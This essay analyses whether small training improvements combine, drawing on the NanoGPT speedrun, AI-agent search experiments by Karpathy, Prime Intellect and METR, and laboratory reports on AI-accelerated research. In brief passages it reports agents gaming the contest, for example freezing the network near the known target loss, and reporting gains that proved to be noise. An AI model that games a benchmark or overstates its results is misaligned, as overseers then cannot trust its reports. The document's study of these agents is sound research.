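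Of the 74 records on Brunborg's list before this jump, down to 67.6 seconds, half had cut the time by about 1 per cent or less. Anyone judging by those records would have expected more small gains.

The jump also makes it uncertain again whether the older gains still help. Bigram Hash Embedding gives the model a learned vector for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and the 39.9-second record used a much larger table for longer sequences. Both do part of what the hints now do. Removing them one at a time from the 6.7-second recipe would show whether they still help, and the same test would work for learning-rate schedules that contestants tuned for runs of several minutes.

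### Carrying the changes to larger models

The speedrun also has a medium track, which started from a model with 350 million parameters and has a target loss of 2.92 nats. According to Gundlach, most of the progress there came from adopting the small track's changes, essentially in one step. The speedups on the two tracks were similar, though slightly greater on the small one. Training curves for a model with 1.5 billion parameters show the same pattern.

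Because the whole package was adopted at once, this is good evidence that the combination works in a larger model, but weak evidence about any single part. The total could have looked the same if a few changes had stopped working and others had become more valuable. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the changes are unlikely to work at larger scale. These include settings tuned for one model size.

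Gundlach found no change in the speedrun whose benefit clearly grows with compute, but a contest of this kind could hardly reveal one.

### Karpathy's automated search

An AI agent can extend such a chain without human contestants. In March 2026 Karpathy gave an agent the training code of nanochat, his small language-model project, and left it to run a greedy search, judging each change by the validation loss after a brief training run. He named the system autoresearch.

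gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a retelling of Karpathy's announcement, gives the results. Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes on a model with 12 layers and kept about 20. Karpathy then put the 20 changes into a model with 24 layers. The training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11 per cent, which works out at about 0.6 per cent for each change. Fortune (2026) reports the same counts and the same overall speedup.

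A greedy search with so many trials can easily keep changes that only appear to help. If none of the 700 changes had any effect and each had a 3 per cent chance of looking useful by luck, the agent would have kept about 21. The number of changes it kept is therefore no evidence that they worked.

The test on the larger model is much better evidence, because luck in the small runs can't speed up a new run of a different model. The agent had selected changes by validation loss, but Karpathy judged the larger model by the measure used in nanochat's *Leaderboard*. This is the time eight H100s need to train a model that beats OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score over 22 tests. Together, the 20 changes clearly worked, but some of them could still have contributed nothing.

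gu-log calls the 20 improvements "additive", but in a greedy search that can mean simply that each one still helped after the earlier ones.

Part of the gain came from settings that nobody had tuned well enough. Karpathy had considered nanochat fairly well tuned by hand, but the project was young. Its leaderboard had started at 3.04 hours in late January, and two more hand-made entries had cut the time to 2.76 hours by February 5. A search that starts from a less well-tuned baseline should find more improvements, and they may be easier to combine.

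In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. The time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, another 8 per cent. Karpathy wrote that the agent returned a lot of tuning but also some useful architecture changes. One was the smear gate, which blends part of the previous token's vector into each token's own. It had saved 0.7 per cent in the speedrun, where the model, the data pipeline and the target all differed.

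### Agents that add but rarely remove

The company Prime Intellect ran a much larger search on a third track of the speedrun. This track fixes the model architecture and the data, and allows changes only to the optimizer, the schedules, the starting parameters and related settings. Entries are ranked by how many steps they need to reach the target loss. Since every entry adjusts the same process, the improvements should be more likely to interfere with one another than in the main contest.

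Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent.

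The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but neither improved on the baseline when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new. They also depended on the human contestants, whose new methods they copied from the public repository into their own recipes. Both agents' best recipes included one of these methods, Contra-Muon.

On their own, the agents kept adding components and seldom tried removing any, so Prime Intellect had them run leave-one-out tests on their best recipes. In the most thorough round, which also retuned some settings, the agent removed several components that were slowing training and saved about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human record. Some of these components may have helped when first added but become harmful after later changes. Others may only have appeared to help. A greedy search that only adds components can therefore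 end with some that make the result worse.

The agents also rejected some methods too early. They didn't always retune the learning rate before testing a new optimizer. In the first session they gave up on SOAP, an optimizer that works with whole weight matrices, but the best recipes of the last session used it for some layers. Codex sometimes stopped a run before the learning rate had finished falling, which can make a slower-starting method look worse than it is.

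Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports 153 further runs with 18 newer AI models. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't copy from the human contestants, though many of their methods resembled published ones. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human entry by then took 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closed 82 per cent of the gap. No other model closed more than 54 per cent.

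Most of the models came up with similar ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully. After adding a change, they retested the older parts of the recipe and removed any that no longer helped. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, deleted two components that had produced its previous record, because a new way of normalizing the updates had made both unnecessary. It would not have found this overlap if it had only added changes.

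Claude Opus 5 set a record by returning to a setting it had tuned under an older recipe. When Fable 5 could no longer improve the result by changing one setting at a time, it tried pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone and found some that helped together. It saved another 31 steps by retesting an old idea late in the run. Weaker models often abandoned a whole family of methods after one failed run, even when a bug in their own code caused the failure.

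The stronger models' records are unlikely to be lucky runs. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe with eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in 1,000 attempts. The ranking of the AI models is less certain, because two runs by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect continued only each model's most promising run for several days.

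### What another one per cent costs

METR's July study estimated how much human work each gain in the main speedrun took. The two contestants it interviewed had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. They remembered spending about 142 hours on six of those records, which together cut the time by 9.8 per cent. That is about 14 hours for each 1 per cent, though individual records ranged from 4 hours to more than 50.

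METR then had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. The average was 10 hours for each 1 per cent. On the six records from the interviews, the model's estimates were too low by more than a third, so METR multiplied every estimate by 1.58. This raised the average to about 16 hours per 1 per cent, or roughly $2,500 at a wage of $150 an hour.

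The true cost could be quite different. METR's 95 per cent interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which alone gives a range of about $1,600 to $3,900. The estimate also leaves out time that contestants spent on general thinking. One of the two put this at 500 hours over a year, equal to nearly a third of the 1,650 hours that METR estimates everyone spent on all the records.

Before the 19th record, each 1 per cent cut in training time cost about $200 of work. The cost then jumped to about $2,500 and stayed there while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. Each second saved still became twice as expensive over that period, because 1 per cent of the run was half as many seconds by the end.

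Much of the jump is probably because early contestants mostly imported ideas that other researchers had spent months developing, and METR counted only the contestants' own hours. By the AI model's estimates, an invented change takes about eight times as much work as an imported one for the same speedup. But METR had told the model in its instructions that inventions were likely to have taken a lot of time, so the factor of eight is partly an assumption.

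The claim that effort has stayed flat since then is somewhat better supported. The AI model was also told that the code grows more complex during the contest and takes longer to change safely. That should have raised its later estimates, but they showed no trend. Both contestants also said that finding an improvement had not become quicker or slower for them. However, the AI model's estimates agreed poorly with the contestants' own. For one record, it estimated 7 hours, while the contestant remembered 40.

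### How agents compare on cost

METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 GPUs and up to five days. When METR reran the results, Claude Opus 4.8 had cut the time by about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 per cent. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, reported progress that turned out to be noise. At $2,500 for each 1 per cent, human contestants would have cut the time by about 4 per cent with the same $10,000.

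The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because METR's setup encouraged them to run many experiments, which made up 70 to 90 per cent of their costs. The human figure excludes computing costs, but the two contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records. METR expects a more efficient setup to lower the agents' costs without raising the speedup they eventually reach.

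The agents' results also show how selection inflates a chain of small gains. METR lists the main changes each agent made and the speedup each appeared to bring during the search. These gains add up to about 1.9 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.5, more than the reruns confirmed. A likely reason is that the agents kept changes partly because their test runs had been lucky. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, so it had many chances of a lucky run. Overlap can't easily explain the difference, because the gains come from successive steps of one search and should add up to the total.

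Some of the confirmed speedup was also of little use outside the contest. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The rejected changes included a rule that froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 nats of the target, which saves time in the contest but depends on knowing exactly where the run will stop. Most of the acceptable changes were adjustments to settings. The maintainer thought the best was GPT-5.5's improvement to data loading, which doesn't depend on the target and could help other projects.

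AI agents have also had a small part in the official records. Four of the first 77 list an agent beside a human contestant, and those four records together cut the time by about 4 per cent. One of the agents discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings for months, which the human contestants had missed.

Agents can look more capable than they are when they start from an old record. In METR's trial runs from a five-minute record from 2024, one model wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named several from memory. Those changes had already been shown to work together, so combining them again did not test whether the agent could find gains that add up. None of the models seemed to know of records later than the one METR used in the main study.

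### Overlap or fewer ideas

Overlap between gains and a shortage of good ideas would both make contestants spend more hours on failures for every success. With overlap, a new idea fails because the recipe already supplies most of what it offers. If the best ideas were instead found first, the remaining ones have small effects on any recipe.

The two contestants in METR's study noticed that good ideas were getting harder to find. They thought their better tools and sharper intuition made up for it, which fits with the cost staying level. But they couldn't easily tell apart the two causes of the difficulty, because an idea that would have sped up the 2024 baseline but doesn't improve the current record looks like any other failed idea.

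The records since July show that large gains were still available. One cut the time by 41 per cent and the next by 83 per cent, while none of the records behind METR's $2,500 figure had cut it by more than 8 per cent. Neither jump came from further adjusting the same few settings. The n-gram hints used idle processors and text that the model would never have had time to process. Contestants may have been running out of ways to refine their existing approach, but they could still find new ones.

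To test directly for overlap, one could add each change that set a record after January 2025 to the original 45-minute recipe separately. If a change that saved 1 per cent when it set the record saves 5 per cent there, it overlaps with the changes made in between. If it again saves about 1 per cent, its effect was small from the start. Some changes would have to be left out because they improve parts that the original program lacks. Testing 60 changes with ten runs each would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, roughly a quarter of what Prime Intellect's two agents used in May.

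## Whether stackable gains support steady progress

The speedrun is a small case of a broader argument about AI. If laboratories keep finding modest improvements and adding them to their recipes, AI systems should keep getting better even if nobody has another idea as important as the transformer. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers keep finding new training improvements at a cost they can bear.
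2. Most of an improvement's gain survives when they add it to the best current recipe.
3. Testing improvements on that recipe stays affordable.
4. Improvements that work on small models also work on large ones.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described progress in much this way in 2025, in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", changes with a compute-equivalent gain above 1. Most have a gain of about 1.2, some about 2, and a rare few about 10. He guessed that such progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4 a year, which would take two multipliers of 2 or about eight of 1.2. A single multiplier of 10 is equivalent to nearly 13 multipliers of 1.2.

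### How fast ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Whether progress slows depends on how quickly the difficulty rises compared with the effort. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson describe this with a number *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools around a finished model. If *S* is the quality of the software and *R* is the total research so far, then

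$$S \propto R^{\,r}$$

If *R* grows by 20 per cent a year and *r* is 1.5, software improves by about 31 per cent a year for as long as both numbers hold. Steady progress therefore requires research to keep growing, but it doesn't require *r* to be above any particular value. If a field does the same amount of research every year, *R* doubles between year 10 and year 20 but then takes until year 40 to double again, and each doubling of software also takes longer than the last.

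The value *r* = 1 becomes important if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the system needs half the computation, so the same hardware can run two copies. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before, *r* is below 1. The doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, *r* is above 1. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and the model predicts infinite progress within eight months, although physical limits would prevent this.

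Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* from several fields, most of them made by Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Training image classifiers | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

Both estimates are very uncertain. The estimate for image classifiers ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent in American programming jobs and computing degrees.

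For AI software as a whole, Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* is between 1 and 4. They adjust the figure for image classifiers upward, partly because efficiency estimates leave out new capabilities and partly because they assume that training gains multiply with gains from later steps such as fine-tuning. They think either adjustment could double *r*. But the second adjustment assumes that gains stack, so an estimate of *r* that includes it can't be evidence that they do.

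Critics object that researchers need compute to test their ideas. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two-thirds in producing research. On that assumption, doubling the number of researchers without adding compute raises research output by only 26 per cent (2 to the power ⅓), and the effective returns fall about threefold, to below 1. Eth and Davidson make a smaller correction for fixed hardware, which puts returns between 0.5 and 2. They also concede that growing compute may have given past researchers new easy ideas at each scale. Both points weaken a forecast of runaway progress on fixed hardware more than one of ordinary progress, because laboratories are still adding compute. Without more compute, however, small steps may not keep coming at the same rate.

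In the speedrun, each further 1 per cent improvement took about the same amount of human work while the training time halved. This gives the premise some support, although contestants were also getting better tools and more practice.

### What algorithmic progress consists of

Byrnes describes two views of machine learning. The first is that people working on a problem quite quickly get close to the most efficient solution their data and hardware allow. The second is that there is always a large stock of improvements left, which would together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude but take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes leans towards the first view, partly because he estimates that changes to the learning algorithm, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018. A tenfold gain over that period would still be progress of around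 30 per cent a year.

He puts the rest of what people call algorithmic progress into other categories. Some changes made long texts practical by reducing the memory that attention needs, but he doesn't know how to express their value as a saving in compute. Others, such as training on human ratings of answers, gave models abilities that earlier ones lacked, so there may be no earlier amount of compute to compare with.

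Byrnes thinks engineering for particular hardware might speed up a hasty first version 20-fold, and a version that engineers have already worked on for months perhaps threefold. These gains are limited, since a chip can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. Some of this work only restores efficiency that a laboratory had lost. Suppose its chips use 60 per cent of their capacity for useful arithmetic, and this drops to 40 per cent when the laboratory connects many more of them. If engineers bring it back to 60 per cent, they make training 1.5 times as efficient, but no more efficient than it was before the expansion. Anyone who multiplies the 1.5 by the growth in compute counts part of the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's fourfold figure includes some such double counting, though he admits that Amodei knows far more about training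 language models than he does.

As a check, he compares the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000, with the $73 it took to match it with nanochat in early 2026. He splits the 600-fold reduction as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering for the hardware | 2.5 |

Byrnes chose these guesses so that their product is 600, and he calls them only plausible. If they are roughly right, changes of the kind tested together in the Rainbow, ResNet and language-model experiments account for about a quarter of the reduction on a logarithmic scale, and data accounts for a third. A laboratory could therefore run short of improvements to the learning algorithm and still make progress for some time, but few experiments have tested whether data improvements stack.

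### A constant discount and a growing one

The joint tests found that combined gains are usually smaller than expected from the separate gains. This shortfall may only slow progress if it stays the same as more improvements are added to the training recipe, but it may stop progress if it grows.

Suppose a laboratory finds twenty improvements a year, each with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.02. If the gains multiply, the recipe becomes 1.49 times as efficient each year. If only two-thirds of the combined gain survives, measured on a logarithmic scale, the recipe becomes 1.30 times as efficient. If the same fraction survives every year, each tenfold saving in compute takes 8.7 years instead of 5.8.

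Suppose the discount grows, so that each year's logarithmic gain is half that of the year before. The total can never exceed twice the first year's gain, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never adds up to more than 1. The recipe becomes 1.49 times as efficient in the first year, but it never exceeds about 2.2 times its starting efficiency, however long the laboratory works.

In a third case, the gain in year *n* is 1/*n* of the first year's. The total then has no ceiling, but each further increase by the same factor takes longer than the last. This is roughly what happens when *r* is constant and a field does the same amount of research each year.

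| Years | Full gain | Two-thirds survives | Gain falls as 1/*n* | Gain halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 52 | 14 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

One early measurement can't show whether the discount is constant or growing. A laboratory with a constant discount of a third looks worse after one year than one whose gains halve every year, but is more than six times as far ahead after ten. Nearly all the evidence on language models comes from single early measurements. Sengupta's five changes kept about three-quarters of their separate gains, and the Apertus changes kept about 80 per cent. To find out whether the discount grows, someone would have to measure the share of the gains that survives after five changes, then after ten, twenty and forty, drawing the changes at random so that the best didn't all come first.

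Whether the discount depends on time or on the contents of the recipe also matters now that AI agents do some of the searching. If gains shrink because the recipe already contains so many improvements, agents that find improvements twice as fast get the laboratory close to the ceiling of 2.2 in half the time, but they don't raise it.

### The cost of searching combinations

Testing 20 candidate changes one at a time takes 20 tests, testing every pair takes 190, and testing every combination, including the recipe with no changes, takes 1,048,576. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes in two days. At that pace, the single tests would take about an hour and a half, the pairs 13 hours, and all the combinations more than eight years.

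If the gains are additive, testing each change on its own is enough, because keeping every change that helps gives the best possible recipe. If any two changes can interact in any way, finding the best recipe is NP-hard, which means that every known method that always finds it becomes impractically slow on some long lists of changes. Suppose every change gains one point, but certain pairs clash and lose two points when used together. The best recipe is then the largest group of changes in which no two clash. Finding it is the same problem as finding the largest group of guests at a party who are all strangers to one another, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

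This hardness is less of a problem for AI research than it sounds, because it applies only to the calculation done once all the pair effects are known. If twenty changes interact only in pairs, one baseline run, 20 single runs and 190 pair runs are enough to measure every effect, and an ordinary computer can then score all of the roughly one million combinations in seconds. The training runs take much more computing, and noise means they have to be repeated, so far more than 211 are needed.

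In a language model with a loss of 3 nats, 1.1 are reducible by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. With their exponent for the modern transformer, a 2 per cent gain in compute lowers the loss by about 0.002 nats. Repeated runs in Sengupta's experiment had a standard deviation of 0.0036. If this model varies as much, the experimenter needs about 25 runs with the change and 25 without it before the gain is twice its standard error. Showing that one such change removes a third of another's gain would require about 450 runs of each of four recipes, which is too many to repeat for 190 pairs.

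Showing that a whole package works takes far fewer runs than measuring each improvement separately. Even if a third of the gain disappears, twenty 2 per cent improvements together lower the loss by about 0.027 nats, which is large enough to see in a single pair of runs. A factorial experiment falls between the two, since about 50 well-chosen runs can estimate all twenty average effects, provided interactions don't distort them too much.

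### How far one step at a time can go

Greedy search builds a training recipe by repeatedly adding the change that helps most. In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that, for a fixed number of changes, this gets at least 63 per cent of the gain from the best possible choice. The proof assumes that adding a change never makes the recipe worse and never increases the gain from another change.

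For the proof, suppose the limit is ten changes, and call the distance between the current recipe and the best ten-change recipe the gap. Adding all ten of the best recipe's changes to the current recipe would close the gap. Gains only shrink as a recipe fills up, so the ten changes' separate gains on the current recipe must add up to at least the gap. At least one of them must therefore close a tenth or more of it, and each greedy step leaves at most nine-tenths. After ten steps, at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the original gap is left. As the limit grows, this bound approaches 1/*e*, about 37 per cent.

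The method in the theorem is more thorough than Karpathy's agent was, because it tests every remaining change before each step. Choosing ten changes out of twenty this way takes 155 tests. Real changes also break both of the theorem's conditions. LayerScale and SwiGLU together made an image network worse than it was with neither, and in Sengupta's runs experts increased the benefit of Muon. The 63 per cent figure is a reason to expect greedy search to do reasonably well when changes mostly overlap, but it isn't guaranteed for any actual recipe.

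A laboratory can still make progress without finding the best recipe, because it only has to improve on the one it is using. If the best choice would make training 1.49 times as efficient and greedy search achieves 63 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, training becomes 1.28 times as efficient. The laboratory can then try new candidates the next year.

A more serious objection is that greedy search can get stuck at a recipe that no single change improves, even though a very different recipe would be much better. ConvNeXt's designers got past such points by copying a design that already worked. Testing all pairs catches some of these cases, but larger groups quickly become too numerous to test. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 15,504 groups of five, and testing all the groups of five would take six weeks at the pace of Karpathy's agent. With 100 candidates,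 there are 75 million groups of five. If an advance needs five changes at once, someone probably has to understand why they work together.

A recipe is stuck only relative to a particular list of candidate changes, though. If none of this year's twenty ideas improves it, the next published optimizer still may, or a new chip may run a rejected layer fast enough to make it useful. In Prime Intellect's contest, the best agents also resumed progress by deleting old parts and trying pairs of changes that each hurt alone. This suggests that progress by small steps may include pauses, which would be long if the field had few new ideas.

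### Paying for the experiments

New ideas have to share the limited compute available for testing them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, ten times as much labour with the same compute gives only 3.5 times the progress. If AI agents produce ideas much faster than laboratories add compute, more and more of those ideas will have to wait to be tested.

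Eth and Davidson point out that efficiency gains also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a better method trains the same small model with half the compute, a laboratory can run twice as many tests on the same hardware. They expect automated researchers to save more compute by catching bugs before a run starts, choosing more informative experiments and stopping runs once the important results are in. Stopping early needs care because some changes, such as Rainbow's distributional learning, show their benefit only late in a run.

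Cheaper testing also does not fully offset smaller gains. Halving the size of a gain quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so each run must cost a quarter as much to keep the cost of a discovery the same. Laboratories can avoid this by testing several changes together, but they will then keep some that don't help.

### From small models to large ones

Laboratories can afford thousands of runs on small models but very few on large ones. Eth and Davidson argue that small runs can be a good guide to large ones. Their main example is that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

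But OpenAI was predicting how one recipe would improve with scale. Choosing between two recipes is harder, because the prediction error has to be smaller than the difference in loss between them, which for a 2 per cent gain is a few thousandths of a nat. Careful groups can disagree even about a change with a much larger gain, as the dispute over Muon shows.

Some failures are tolerable. Suppose that of twenty 2 per cent improvements, fourteen carry over in full to a large model, four do nothing and two each reduce efficiency by 2 per cent. Together they still make training 1.27 times as efficient. But a change that makes a large run break down, as HybridNorm did at 3 billion parameters, can cancel the benefit of all the others. If a single change is responsible, engineers can find it in about five runs by repeatedly halving the list of candidates, but if two changes break training only in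 combination, halving the list may separate them and hide the fault.

Small tests can also miss an improvement that matters only at scale, such as the switch to Chinchilla scaling. Byrnes notes that it took a series of very large training runs to expose the flaw in the older scaling rule. A laboratory that relied entirely on small experiments would keep finding small gains without ever noticing such a flaw.

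### Large shifts

Small improvements may not drive progress. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, two changes, one of them the switch to the transformer, supplied 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Even if gains combined in full, it would take about 116 improvements of 2 per cent to equal one tenfold gain.

More recent evidence also points to a large shift. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence that progress has sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures of AI capability it examines. The best fit for those three was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher, and their trend was two to three times as steep. The jump fits the view that occasional shifts matter most. The steeper slope is more ambiguous, because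 a new approach also makes new small improvements possible, such as the loss functions and sampling rules that developers have been adding to reinforcement learning recipes since.

A large change in architecture can make earlier tuning worthless. Much of what people had learned about regularizing LSTMs was no use for transformers, and a laboratory that switches to a new design may find that its learning rates, schedules and fast code all suit the old one. Some techniques do carry over, such as cosine decay, which was part of the recipes for training image models in 2018 and later became standard in language models.

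Accumulated small gains can delay a shift to a better design. Suppose seven years of improvements at 30 per cent a year have made an old design about six times as efficient as when it was new. Someone then invents a design that is four times as efficient as the old one was at the same stage. The new design would win by a factor of four after equal tuning, but it loses a direct test today. Greedy search would reject it, and a sensible laboratory with a deadline might too. The inventor's best chance is to show that the new design's advantage grows with compute, or to tune it until the comparison is fair.

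### What laboratories reported in autumn 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development as a whole, and that AI was automating some parts of it while humans remained involved. Neither finding counts against the argument from small steps, because that argument doesn't require progress to speed up.

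Within two months, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the company's recent progress. The two statements may describe different periods, or the contribution may be smaller than "major" suggests.

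Anthropic's risk report of August, as summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), described research as significantly faster with AI's help but not yet twice as fast. In September the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee it and where the compute goes. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent. It did none of the work entirely on its own. Anthropic drew a sample of about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude models then investigated and rated how automated each kind of task was. These figures don't measure how fast the recipe improves, and the quarter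 of the research that Claude leads could be the easiest quarter.

METR drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

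Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what it would take to double the overall pace of progress in AI capability. She treats capability as the product of training compute and all the compute multipliers found so far. If training compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers have to grow two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experimental compute, and if the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Each new multiplier also takes more work to find than the last, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12 times. The match is interesting but not strong evidence, because people are poor judges of their own speed and the calculation depends on several rough assumptions, including that the gains from separate multipliers multiply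 when combined.

Tadepalli questions how much of the acceleration AI caused. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and once he allows for that, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. In his account, the faster pace depends on growing compute for experiments as well as a better supply of ideas.

METR's most relevant finding for the argument from small steps is that it observed no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the discount on new improvements were growing, METR should have seen such diminishing returns, unless faster discovery masked them. Outsiders can't check whether that happened, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of the evidence that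 METR found most informative.
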